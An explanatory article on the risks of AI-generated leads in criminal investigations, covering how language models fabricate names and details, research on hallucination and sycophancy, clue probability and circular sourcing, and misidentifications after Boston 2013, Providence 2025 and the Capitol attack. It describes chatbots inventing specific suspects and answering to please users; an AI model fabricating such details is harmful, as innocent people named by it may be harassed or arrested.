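# Risks of AI-generated leads in amateur and professional criminal investigations

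## What a lead is, and how an AI system can invent one

An AI-generated lead is information from an AI system that people use to decide where to look next in a criminal investigation. A chatbot may name a suspect, an image model may sharpen a face, and face recognition software may list people who resemble someone on camera. Police officers, journalists, online volunteers and people who want to know who committed a crime in the news all use such systems. Much of what the systems produce is true and useful, but some of it has no source, and a person named as a result may be harassed or arrested for something someone else did.

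Investigations had false leads before chatbots existed, because witnesses misremember and crowds jump to conclusions. An AI system that can be wrong therefore doesn't necessarily add a new danger. Whether it does depends on how a false detail arises, how convincing it looks, and what people do with it before anyone checks it.

### From a tip to evidence

Suppose someone breaks into a hardware shop at night and takes the cash box. The next morning, a neighbour phones the police to say that a grey van with a ladder on its roof was outside at two o'clock. The call is a tip, a report that reaches investigators from outside. It contains a lead, which is information that suggests where to look next but proves nothing by itself. The detective now has a reason to check the cameras along the road, and one at a petrol station shows the driver of a van matching that description at twenty past two. The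 detective runs the image through face recognition software, which ranks a local roofer as the most similar person in its collection of photographs. The roofer is now a candidate match. The software has measured how alike two pictures are, which cannot show whether he was near the shop.

Then the detective writes in the file that the driver is the roofer. That sentence is an identification, a claim that a named person is the one investigators are looking for. If he is the wrong man, it is a misidentification. The detective has received no new information since the ranked list, but a colleague who opens the file a week later may not notice that only the wording has changed. Evidence is material that bears on whether the claim is true and that a court can weigh. The cash box would be evidence against the roofer if officers found it in his van, and a hospital record that puts him in a bed forty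 miles away would be evidence in his favour. Police value tips like the neighbour's call because they can lead to evidence of either kind, but the call itself contains none.

American police guidance makes much the same distinction. The Global Justice Information Sharing Initiative's *Tips and Leads Issue Paper* (2007), from a body that advises the US Attorney General, treats tips and leads together as uncorroborated reports of possible crime. It ranks them as "mere suspicion" on a scale from no suspicion to fact. It recommends that agencies try to confirm or refute each one on receipt, label it as unresolved or unfounded, and keep uncorroborated tips out of regular bulletins. A later summary from the same body, *Tips and Leads & Threats to Life Task Team*, adds that nobody knows whether a tip is accurate without further information or analysis. The International Association of Chiefs of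 Police (2008) similarly advises investigators to use other people's testimony, documents or further police work to verify what paid or confidential informants tell them.

Amateurs have no warrants or informants, so they work mostly with open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is investigation using publicly available material such as posts, photographs, videos, maps and records. The standard handbook is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) published with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Koenig, a director of that centre, counts as open-source anything that anyone can get by observation, request or payment, but excludes material obtained illegally or through a court order. A chatbot's answer fits this definition awkwardly because anyone can request it, but it is useful to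 an investigation only so far as it leads to a post, picture or record that a second person can look up.

### How a language model fills in a missing detail

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, learns from a vast body of text which words tend to follow which. Suppose someone asks it who broke into the hardware shop. The training text includes many crime reports, in which a sentence about a burglary often continues with a full name, an age and a street, so the model has learned the form of the answer very well. But perhaps only one local article mentioned this burglary, or none did. The model can still assign a probability to every possible next word, and some names get higher probabilities because they are common or suit the region. The system picks one, then chooses an age and a street in the same way, each to fit the words before it. Unless the chatbot also searches for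 a record and finds one, no step in this process compares the name with anything outside the model. The result is a fabrication, a specific detail without any source, which researchers usually call a hallucination.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for the day and month of Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn.

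"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts from the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. A system that generates true statements must in effect do this sorting for every statement it might produce. The paper proves that the system's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, less some correction terms that are usually small. Sorting is easy for spelling, which has patterns to learn, but hard for birthdays, which have no pattern and offer 364 wrong dates for each right one. This leads to a rule of thumb for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It should still get Einstein's right, because many texts repeat it. The names of witnesses to a minor burglary are close to the worst case, since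 they follow no pattern and few texts repeat them.

Developers then train the model further to behave as an assistant, and this second stage could in principle teach it to say that it does not know or to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know", so developers who choose models by these scores favor models that guess. The guesses also tend to be specific, because a grader can mark "30 September" as correct but may not accept "some time in autumn".

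Research on the internal workings of language models suggests that many of them detect when an answer is missing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in one of the company's Claude models that by default makes the model reply that it has too little information. A second group of features, active for well-known people and things, switches this default off. When the researchers artificially activated those features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no other facts about the person. This is a concern in criminal cases because people ask about just such half-familiar figures, for example a local official or a shopkeeper who was once in the news. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports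 a related pattern in ten small open models, in which early components push towards an answer and later ones push back, often too weakly. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the questions that had no answer.

The wording of a question also matters. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on terms and entities that do not exist. The models invented an answer 33.4% of the time when a question assumed the thing existed and asked what it was, compared with 16.2% when the question asked whether it existed. *HalluScore* (2026), which used questions in Arabic, found that false premises produced errors in every model it tested. "Who did the police arrest for the burglary?" carries this risk if the police have arrested nobody. A user with a theory may increase the risk. As *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of causes, developers train models on human ratings,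 and human raters prefer answers that agree with them.

Researchers disagree about whether fabrication is inevitable. The same review cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system would never fabricate if it looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else. The two positions are compatible, since such a system would be of little use to a detective with a new case, but how often a system fabricates still depends on choices developers make.

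Hallucination rates now vary widely. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, so 4% means that the model almost always abstained or gave a partial answer when it lacked the correct one. The questions cover fields such as law, health and software, and the score may not carry over to a criminal case. Progress also differs across tasks. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they named, and the best of them was no better than the best model of 2024. An investigator who asks a model for a name usually does not know which of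 these rates applies.

### Why a precise account is more believable

Each detail added to a story is one more thing that could be false. "The burglar drove a van" is at least as probable as "the burglar drove a grey van and used to work at the shop", because the second is true only when the first is. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people's judgments often break this rule. In its best-known problem, reproduced in Vanderbilt University's *The Conjunction Fallacy*, readers learn that Linda is outspoken and cares about social justice. Many then think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Some psychologists reply that these readers are making a sensible guess about what the questioner means. Either way, the extra detail makes the story fit better, and people readily take a good fit as a sign of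 truth.

Experiments also suggest that detail makes AI answers more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged claims before and after reading an AI response. They were more likely to change their minds when the response contained more facts, figures and citations. A moderately confident tone also changed more minds, but a highly confident one changed no more than a hesitant one. The AI's answers to the factual questions were all correct, so the experiment doesn't show how well people resist false detail. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing that, because its models were often wrong. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in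 text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with more checkable claims tended to persuade people more, whether the persuader was a human or an AI.

Research is mixed on whether details make a witness more believable. Mock jurors have tended to believe a witness who offers details over an opposing witness who offers none, but Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* reports four studies by Bell and Jones (1994) in which minor details had no significant effect on judgments of honesty. It also cites an experiment in which witnesses who identified the right culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately than others did. Detail is therefore a poor guide to accuracy even when the witness was there. In a human account, it at least suggests that someone was in a position to see something, whereas a language model can easily produce the same kind of detail about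 a street that does not exist.

### What a second clue is worth

Leads need checking because a clue that rules out nearly everyone can still fit many innocent people. Suppose one of the 500,000 adults in a city is the culprit, and a clue fits the culprit and 1 in 10,000 of the others. About 50 innocent adults also fit the clue, so the probability that a person who fits it is guilty is about 1 in 51, or 2%. The size of the population matters as much as the rarity of the clue. If the culprit were one of 5,000 adults in a town, the same clue would give a probability of about two in three.

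Suppose a second clue, independent of the first, fits the culprit and 1 in 1,000 innocent people. Of the 50 innocent people who fit the first clue, an average of 0.05 will also fit the second. The probability of guilt for someone who fits both is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.05), or about 95%. Independent corroboration, which is support from a source that did not get the claim from the first source, strengthens a lead in this way.

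If the second clue was copied from the first, the same 50 innocent people fit both, and the probability of guilt stays at 2%. Circular sourcing is when several reports look independent but all come from one origin. Ten such reports provide no more evidence than one. Even a modest doubt about independence makes the second clue much weaker evidence. If there is a 10% chance that the second source copied the first, about five innocent people would be expected to fit both clues, and the probability of guilt is about 17%.

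The calculation assumes that the culprit is in the city and certainly fits each genuine clue, and that investigators know nothing else about anyone. It also assumes that the first clue is real. If a chatbot invented it, the culprit is no more likely to fit it than anyone else, so it is useless as evidence. A genuine second clue would then leave about 500 innocent people under suspicion. Someone who fit both clues would have about a 0.2% probability of being guilty, but an investigator who trusted both would put it at 95%.

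Asking the same chatbot again does not corroborate its answer. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The answers were mostly reliable, with a handful of clear inconsistencies. An answer that changes from day to day, like Kalai's three birthdays, is a useful warning, but a consistent answer can still be wrong because it comes from the same model each time. A second chatbot may have learned from the same mistaken article. Corroboration has to come from a source other than a chatbot, such as a court record or a person who was present.

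An account of each case should therefore establish what a person or system invented or got wrong, who relied on it, and which check worked or was missing.

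## Crowds that named the wrong people: Boston 2013 and Providence 2025

The search for the Boston Marathon bombers in April 2013 took place years before chatbots were widely used, so it shows how much harm false leads can do without them. After the shooting at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, in December 2025, people online accused an innocent student, but a post on a public forum also helped the police find the man they were looking for.

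### Boston, April 2013

At 2:49 p.m. on Monday 15 April 2013, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 260. The FBI asked the public for photographs and videos of the scene. Users of Reddit, a site of volunteer-moderated discussion forums, started a forum called r/findbostonbombers to gather such pictures and look for suspects in them. The forum's home page had rules against making images of suspects go viral and posting personal information about them, according to Global News' *Reddit GM apologizes for dangerous speculation stemming from Boston bombers subreddit*.

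After the FBI published pictures of dark, exploded backpacks, users of Reddit and the message board 4chan searched the crowd photographs for people with similar bags. Two of those they noticed were teenage runners who had nothing to do with the attack. The New York Post ran their photograph on its front page under the headline "Bag Men", as GBH's *Social Media's Rush to Judgment in the Boston Bombings* (2013) recounts. According to VICE, one of the two went to the Boston police in tears to clear his name.

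Shortly after 5 p.m. on Thursday 18 April, the FBI released photographs and video of two suspects to get the public's help in identifying them. GBH reported that investigators also hoped to reduce the rumours. The release increased them that night, because people now had two grainy faces to compare with those of people they knew or had seen online.

Many people had seen Sunil Tripathi's face online. He was a 22-year-old philosophy student at Brown who had been missing since 16 March. His family had set up a Facebook page to find him, and it drew nearly a quarter of a million views in its first week, according to Mother Jones' *My Innocent Brother Was Made Into a Bombing Suspect* (2013). At about 7:40 p.m. a former high school classmate tweeted that Tripathi looked like the second suspect. Reddit users took up the idea in a thread, and the family began to receive angry messages. They closed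 the page at around 10 p.m. and contacted the FBI.

During the night the real suspects shot a police officer and fought a gun battle with police in nearby Watertown. People listened to police scanners and posted what they heard on Reddit. Shortly before 3 a.m., people tweeted that the Boston police had named two suspects, Mike Mulugeta and Sunil Tripathi. *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2015) explains where Mulugeta's name came from. An officer had spelled out a surname over the radio, "M as in Mike, Mulugeta", in a matter unrelated to the bombing, and somebody mistook the spelling aid for a first name. Nobody on the scanner had mentioned Tripathi.

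Journalists then made the rumour much harder for the family to escape. Sunil's sister Sangeeta received 58 calls from the media between 3 a.m. and 4:11 a.m. Reporters from the Associated Press, CNN, Bloomberg and Reuters phoned the family that night, and a reporter from Talking Points Memo left a voicemail that presented the scanner story as fact. Employees of BuzzFeed and Politico had helped spread the name online. By morning, about a dozen news vans stood outside the family's house. Early on Friday, Pete Williams of NBC reported that Tripathi was not a suspect. At about 6:45 a.m., the FBI named the bombers as the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev.

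Tripathi had died a month before the bombing, so the accusation did not cause his death, although people sometimes tell the story as if it had. On 25 April the Rhode Island Department of Health confirmed that a body found in the Providence River two days earlier was his, and CJR reports that he had killed himself on 16 March, the day he went missing. The accusation did hurt his family, who still hoped he was alive. His mother kept wanting to answer the phone that night in case the caller was Sunil. Strangers posted abuse on the Facebook page where the family hoped he might one day log on, read their notes and get in touch. Over the following days the family rang back every journalist who had called, to say they were still looking for him.

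On Monday 22 April, Reddit's general manager, Erik Martin, apologised publicly for "online witch hunts and dangerous speculation". In his post, quoted by The World (2016), he explained that Reddit had banned personal information years earlier because attempts to identify someone often ended with users hounding an innocent person. Staff had hoped this search would be different. Reddit closed r/findbostonbombers, and its creator called the forum a mistake, according to BuzzFeed News' *Reddit Apologizes For "Fueling Online Witch Hunts"*. Martin also told Adweek (*Reddit's Role Scrutinized in Boston Bombing Investigation*) that moderators had deleted Tripathi's name from the Boston forum, but by then it had begun to spread on Twitter and in the media.

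### Rumours and corrections on Twitter

Some researchers had hoped that crowds would correct their own mistakes. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, Mendoza and colleagues found about one tweet denying a false rumour for every tweet affirming it. *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern after the Boston bombing. The researchers collected about 10.6 million tweets from 4.7 million accounts between 15 and 21 April, using search terms such as "boston" and "bomb". They chose three rumours that had proved false, read every distinct tweet about them, and classed each tweet as misinformation, correction or other.

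| False rumour | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An eight-year-old girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| US special forces or private security agents were behind the attack | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
| Sunil Tripathi was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

These figures count tweets, not the people who read or believed them. Some tweets are also missing, because Twitter limited collection to 50 tweets a second at busy times and the collection sometimes failed altogether. The difference between these ratios and the one from Chile is still far too large for a few lost hours of data to explain.

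The Tripathi rumour had the best ratio of the three, but that ratio makes the crowd's conduct that night look better than it was. A follow-up paper, *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, 2015), separated tweets that stated a rumour as fact from those that only speculated, passed it on with some doubt, or questioned it. Of the first 725 tweets about Tripathi, 520 were speculation, and the earliest in the collection warned that the FBI's pictures were too grainy to be sure. Then tweets about the scanner appeared, and between 2:40 and 3 a.m. the number of false tweets per ten minutes rose from 40 to 4,690.

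At 3:20 a.m., half an hour after the false claim began spreading widely, one user pointed out that Tripathi had not been mentioned on the scanner. Yet corrections did not outnumber false tweets until 6:48 a.m., when people were already sharing the Tsarnaev name. Many of the later corrections came from users scolding the crowd for its mistake. These raise the overall ratio of corrections to false tweets, but they came too late to help Tripathi's family overnight.

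Retweets also created circular sourcing, which made the evidence look stronger than it was. Of the tweets that stated the Tripathi rumour as fact, 80% were retweets. A reader who saw the two names from twenty accounts might reasonably have thought that many people had heard them on the radio, when most were copying someone else.

Gupta, Lamba and Kumaraguru examined nearly 8 million tweets about the Boston Marathon bombing and classed 29% as rumours or fake content, 20% as accurate information and most of the rest as opinions, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Wake of the Boston Marathon Bombing*. A study in the journal *Natural Hazards* covered two false rumours from Boston and two from Hurricane Sandy. Security Magazine's *During Disasters, Active Twitter Users Likely to Spread Falsehoods* reports that 86% to 91% of active users spread them and that nearly as many did nothing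 to correct them. Because that study started from false tweets, its percentages are probably a poor guide to Twitter users in general.

### Providence, December 2025

On 13 December 2025 a gunman killed two students, Ella Cook and Mukhammad Aziz Umurzokov, and injured nine other people at Brown University, where Tripathi had studied. He left on foot, wearing a medical-type mask. Two days later, according to police, the same man killed the MIT physicist Nuno Loureiro at his home in Brookline, Massachusetts. For several days investigators had video of a man walking in streets near the campus but did not know his name.

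The police detained a military veteran who was not the gunman, and then released him. But the media had already reported his name, and social media users circulated photographs of a different man who shared it, according to Digital Journal.

The accusation against Mustapha Kharbouch, a Palestinian student at Brown, lasted longer. In *Brown University shooting*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, Cercone (2025) traces it to 15 December, when an X account posted Kharbouch's name and photograph beside a police picture of the suspect. The posts drew hundreds of thousands of views. Other users then wrote that his gait matched the suspect's, or falsely claimed that the police had identified him. Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, said at a news conference on 16 December that investigators would be out looking for the person if the name were relevant to the case.

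Kharbouch described what followed in Muslim Advocates' *Mustapha Kharbouch Responds to Anti-Palestinian Online Smear Campaign* (2025), a statement from one of the groups representing him. He woke on 16 December to accusations and received "non-stop death threats and hate speech" while his friends were grieving. His lawyers also had to answer law enforcement's questions about where he had been on the day of the shooting. The lawyers argue that the campaign probably distracted the police from real leads. It took up at least some official time, since law enforcement questioned his lawyers, but it is unclear how much.

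The lead that mattered came from a man known publicly only as John, a Brown alumnus who had met the gunman near the campus on the day of the shooting and found his behaviour odd. John wrote on Reddit's Providence forum that the police should look into a grey Nissan with Florida plates. WBUR (2025) dates the post to 8:30 a.m. on Tuesday 16 December, while O'Brien (2025), in *How the 'Reddit Detective Agency' and surveillance technology helped find the suspect*, puts it a day earlier. Other users urged John to contact the FBI, and he replied that he had. Someone else sent the post to a police tip line. On Wednesday John walked up to officers in the street and told them he had written the post.

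Detectives could now search for a car. Flock Safety runs dozens of cameras in Providence that use AI to read number plates and recognise details such as a vehicle's make, colour and damage. The cameras had recorded the Nissan at least 14 times, beginning nearly two weeks before the shooting. Ocean State Media's *Police release body camera and 911 calls from Brown University shooting* describes how the car led detectives to a rental agency in Boston. The agency's records gave them the name of Claudio Neves Valente, a former Brown graduate student. On Thursday 18 December officers found him dead in a storage facility in Salem, New Hampshire.

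AI therefore helped find Neves Valente, but only after a person had told the police what to look for. The mask made face recognition of little use, and Flock's cameras search for vehicles, not people. Cercone's account of the false accusation describes people comparing photographs and mentions no AI tool. But officials warned that AI-enhanced versions of the pictures they had released could lead to more misidentifications, a problem that also arose in Utah and Minneapolis.

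### How a resemblance becomes an accusation

Tripathi and Kharbouch became targets in much the same way. Someone saw a resemblance and named the person, and other people repeated the name. Then something seemed to confirm it, and strangers began to harass that person or their family.

The resemblance was weak evidence because a blurred picture of a young man fits many others, so something besides the picture has to explain why the crowd settles on one. It probably settled on Tripathi because his face was already familiar from the search for him, and because a missing man is easy to imagine as a fugitive. In Kharbouch's case, O'Brien points to his ethnicity and perceived political views, which, like Tripathi's disappearance, had nothing to do with the crime.

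Naming a person did more damage than noticing a likeness. A stranger can't act on "He looks like the man in the photograph," but can use a full name to find a Facebook page or a parent's phone number. A name also lets people search for more clues, and someone who expects to find guilt can read almost anything as a sign of it. As the name passed from one person to the next, people stopped mentioning the doubts. In Boston, a remark about grainy pictures was being repeated as a police announcement within about seven hours, and in Providence, a pair of photographs side by side became a claim that detectives had found the culprit.

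In both cases, people found it suspicious that web pages had disappeared. When the Tripathis closed their Facebook page to stop the abuse, one Twitter user called its disappearance "weird". Twelve years later, several users with prominent accounts noticed that pages mentioning Kharbouch had vanished from Brown's website and asked what the university was hiding. Brown said that removing such pages was a normal way to protect someone whose personal details people were spreading. Kharbouch's lawyers say the pages came down after the first accusations, which would mean that the accusations led to the removal that then seemed to support them. However, Axios' *Influencers play detective* (2025) says the online attacks followed the disappearance of his profile. Cercone could not establish when Brown removed the pages.

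Claims about the police made the accusations seem more credible. In Boston people cited the police scanner, and in Providence the conservative commentator Jack Posobiec wrote that a source had told him the police were looking into the student. That claim may have been partly true, since investigators did ask Kharbouch's lawyers about his movements. But police look into many people to rule them out, so the claim was not evidence of guilt. The scanner story was easier to test, because anyone who had listened could say that Tripathi's name was never spoken. Reporters phoned the Tripathis, who couldn't know what the police had said. Calling the Boston police or the FBI would have been a better check and would have left the family alone.

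In both cases the rumour faded when the authorities named someone else. Tripathi's family waited about eleven hours for this, and Kharbouch waited three days. How long they waited depended on how quickly investigators solved the case, so a person whom a crowd accuses of an unsolved crime may wait indefinitely. The accused may not get an apology either. Reddit apologised in 2013, but the account that first posted Kharbouch's photograph told him on 19 December, "I never said it was you", and wished him luck. Axios observed that influencers who accuse the wrong person rarely correct themselves, and that the corrections seldom reach as many people as the original claims.

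### Why the police still need public tips

Public involvement can burden investigators, though that may not be reason enough for the public to stay out altogether. During the Providence search, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a former state attorney general, told online speculators to "just shut up" because they could jam tip lines with nonsense. The Police Executive Research Forum (PERF), a research and consulting body that the city hired to review its response, found that tips had inundated officials, who at first had no system able to handle so many. Ocean State Media's *Providence gets high marks for Brown shooting response, but report flags gaps* (2026) adds that investigators spent considerable effort on a credible lead that came to nothing. The journalist Alexis Madrigal told GBH that investigators in Boston had to deal with the false suspects the forums kept producing.

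But without John's tip, the police might have gone on looking for a masked man on foot. The Brown Daily Herald's *External review finds Dec. 13 shooting likely could not have been prevented* (2026) calls his Reddit post integral to finding Neves Valente. The tip solved the case and ended the search, which also helped to clear Kharbouch. It probably did not save a life, because Neves Valente had probably killed himself days before officers found him and, if WBUR's date for the post is right, Loureiro was already dead when John wrote it.

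John had seen the man and the car himself, while the people who accused Kharbouch were comparing pictures of someone they had never met. He also described a vehicle and left it to the police to find out who had driven it. If the Nissan had belonged to a visiting parent, detectives would have lost some hours and the driver would have had an awkward conversation. The police could also check his account against independent records. The City of Providence's summary of PERF's review lists video, number-plate data, vehicle rental records and mobile phone information among the independent sources that supported the identification.

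According to The Brown Daily Herald, a separate review conducted for Brown by the consulting firm Teneo found that campus safety officers already knew John because he often trespassed in the building where the shooting took place. A crowd searching old footage for someone who didn't belong there might well have settled on him as the suspect.

Reddit's record in the two cases suggests that moderation helps but has limits. The chief moderator of the Providence forum told O'Brien that he remembered the Tripathi case and that the forum was wary of witch hunts. Harmful accusations were largely absent there, though they spread on X. The Boston forum had written rules too, but its users broke them, and deleting a name from one site did not remove it from the others. Volunteers who later worked to identify people from the attack on the US Capitol tried to avoid this problem by keeping names private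 until they had checked them.

Police can keep names private more easily than a public forum can. Detectives in Providence used John's description of the car and the camera records to narrow thousands of possible vehicles to two. Only one was connected to the shooting, and the detectives could rule out the other without telling the public who drove it.

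## The Capitol attack: volunteers who checked names and a news site that trusted a gait match

On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters broke into the US Capitol, and many of them filmed themselves doing it. The FBI had an enormous amount of video showing hundreds of people, most of whom it did not recognise, whereas detectives in Boston and Providence had worked from a few poor pictures of one or two men. Volunteers began identifying the people in the video. Michigan Public (2021) described their work as probably the largest open-source investigation that volunteers had ever undertaken on their own initiative.

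The evening before the attack, someone left two pipe bombs near the Capitol, outside the Republican and Democratic party headquarters. That case stayed unsolved for almost five years. In November 2025 The Blaze, a conservative news site, claimed to have solved it with software that compares how people walk, but the woman the site named was innocent.

### From a nickname to a name

The best-known volunteers called themselves Sedition Hunters, after a Twitter account and its hashtag. *Sedition Hunters* (Venkatagiri, Mohanty and colleagues, 2021) puts the community at tens of thousands of people. Michigan Public put it at hundreds, which is probably closer to the number who investigated rather than just shared posts.

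A search often started with a video of someone attacking a police officer. The volunteers gave the person a nickname based on clothing or behaviour. The Los Angeles Times' *On social media, amateur digital sleuths try to help track violent Capitol* (2021) mentions #Scallops and #BaldEagle. Nicknames let people in different places group pictures of the same man before anyone had a theory about who he was. A shared spreadsheet listed the nicknames with links to the pictures.

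Next the volunteers looked for him in other footage. Many rioters had covered their faces or appeared only in poor images, so volunteers gathered as many views of each person as they could and combined them into a composite. Some recognised a brand of clothing or a piece of equipment, which can point to a shop, an organisation or a part of the country. Others built face recognition databases from the riot videos. Searching one could show where else in the crowd a man had been, but not his name.

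Some volunteers searched for names using PimEyes, a face search engine that the Renew Democracy Initiative, an advocacy group, describes as controversial. PBS's *How citizen investigators are helping the FBI track down Jan. 6 rioters* gives an example from a volunteer called Sandy, who had watched a man nicknamed #OrangeGoggleSpiker beating officers in a tunnel at the Capitol. Once Sandy had found a view of his face, face recognition software returned a photograph of a man at his job, who was still only a candidate match. The photograph led the volunteers to his name, which they sent to the FBI with evidence of what he had done on 6 January. Officers later arrested him.

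A face search can easily return two or three similar-looking men, so a volunteer needs other evidence to tell them apart. If one man's holiday photographs showed him in the same unusual jacket as the rioter, the jacket would be independent corroboration because it doesn't depend on facial resemblance.

When the volunteers had no name, they posted the composite with the hashtag #DoYouKnow. The FBI had made a similar appeal in Boston, and people had responded with public guesses. The Sedition Hunters account tried to prevent this by telling people, on the picture, to contact the FBI and not to post names.

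Volunteers who started with a recorded assault had a file of the attacker's clothes and movements before they had a name. This order probably prevented mistakes too, because a wrongly named person would have had to match the file. In Boston, people started with a missing student whose face they knew and looked for signs that he was the bomber.

The FBI repeatedly used the volunteers' findings. One arrest warrant cites a tip from the Sedition Hunters that "provided a possible identity", which is the right way to describe a lead. Another uses the nickname #FlagGaiterCopHater 13 times. A judge postponed one rioter's sentencing after the volunteers found video that appeared to show him assaulting an officer, an offence he had not been charged with. HuffPost's *The FBI's Secret Weapon In The Capitol Attack Manhunt* reports that some dossiers were so thorough that the volunteers had in effect written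 the FBI's affidavits.

By August 2021 prosecutors had filed more than 575 criminal complaints over the attack. The Associated Press' *Judge sets February trial for man charged with planting pipe bombs* (2026) reports that the number of people charged later passed 1,500. President Trump then pardoned them, commuted their sentences or ordered their cases dismissed. Because this clemency covered everyone, it doesn't show whether the volunteers had named the right people. It is unclear how many of the 1,500 the volunteers identified. Their error rate is also unclear, because correct names lead to public arrests but the FBI can discard wrong ones without disclosing them.

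### A hat with three letters

The volunteers adopted their strictest rule only after some of them had accused innocent people. In January 2021 they were trying to identify a man whose hat read "CFD". Some thought this stood for Chicago Fire Department and found a retired Chicago firefighter who looked similar. He was the wrong man, but people named him on Twitter and accused him of murder. Months later, Venkatagiri and colleagues still found tweets repeating the claim, including one from an account with more than 26,000 followers.

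Two clues seemed to point to the firefighter, the three letters and his resemblance to the man in the hat, but the resemblance added very little. The letters could stand for many things, and once people had settled on the Chicago Fire Department, they were searching a group large enough that somebody in it was likely to look like the man. The resemblance would have been stronger evidence if they had noticed it before they knew where the firefighter had worked.

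Image software also misled the volunteers. Someone sharpened a picture of a suspect with a deep learning program, which left marks on his hat that were not in the original, and people inferred that he had taped over a logo. This was generative enhancement, in which an image model adds invented detail, and it happened nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared. The supposed tape looked like a clue to the man's intentions, since someone who covers a logo presumably has something to hide.

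After a string of misidentifications, several prominent accounts told their followers to stop naming suspects in public and to send names to the FBI. Volunteers who spoke to the Los Angeles Times in mid-January said that they already avoided posting names. But nobody could enforce the rule, and criminal justice scholars warned the newspaper that other people online might still name a suspect before the police had checked. Not every group wanted to work with the police. KALW (2022) describes a volunteer called Mary, who opposed mass incarceration. Her group was investigating members of the far-right Oath Keepers but did not report its tips to the FBI.

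The volunteers' rule resembles the American police guidance on tips. Amateurs can keep an uncorroborated name out of circulation by staying silent, but confirming or refuting it is harder for them. They can collect photographs of a man's jacket, but the records that settle a case, such as a phone company's location data, are often available only through a court order.

### The woman who walked like the bomber

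The pipe bombs did not explode. Surveillance cameras had recorded the masked person who planted them, and the FBI offered $500,000 for information. On 8 November 2025, The Blaze published *Former Capitol Police officer a forensic match for Jan. 6 pipe bomber* (Baker and Hanneman, 2025), which accused Shauni Kerkhoff of planting the bombs. Kerkhoff had defended the Capitol as a police officer during the riot and by then worked in security at the CIA.

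The accusation relied on gait analysis, the comparison of how people walk. According to The Debrief's *How Reliable Is Forensic Gait Analysis*, a computer program rated Kerkhoff a 94% match for the person in the surveillance video. An analyst personally put the match closer to 98%, citing visual details that the program can struggle with. The Blaze did not name the analyst. It used footage from an unnamed source that it described as clearer than the video the FBI had published, so readers could not repeat the comparison.

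The Blaze added that several intelligence sources had confirmed its work. CBS News' *How an innocent woman's name was tied to the Jan. 6 pipe* reports that officials under Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had drafted a memo about Kerkhoff after a tip from a person affiliated with a media organisation. The Bulwark's *Lawsuit* describes a lawsuit in which Kerkhoff alleges that Baker had shared his findings with Gabbard's staff before they drafted the memo. It is unclear who the confirming sources were. If they relied on the memo, they were repeating Baker's own claim, and the confirmation was circular.

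Investigators had linked a transit card to a person of interest in the case, and the card's owner lived next door to Kerkhoff, a coincidence that could easily have been mistaken for corroboration. The owner told The Daily Wire, in *There's A New Development To The Blaze's Jan 6 Pipe Bomb Story*, that a friend of his had used the card and Kerkhoff had not.

The FBI had already searched Kerkhoff's home when the article appeared. The only detailed account comes from her lawsuit, on which the FBI declined to comment. Baker began to hint at his findings on a podcast on 5 November, three days before publication. The next day, two agents met Kerkhoff at work and mentioned "online chatter" about her. The CIA put her on leave, and the agents asked to look in her house for a pair of shoes like the bomber's. Soon after she got home, agents arrived with drawn guns, dogs and a bomb-disposal truck while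 a helicopter flew overhead. They searched until eight in the evening, then gave her a polygraph test that lasted into the early hours. After publication, she and her boyfriend hid in the house, fearing for their lives.

The FBI ruled her out because a video showed her playing with her puppies while the bomber was planting the devices. She returned to work a few weeks later. She was lucky to have the video, since few people could prove what they were doing on an ordinary evening almost five years earlier.

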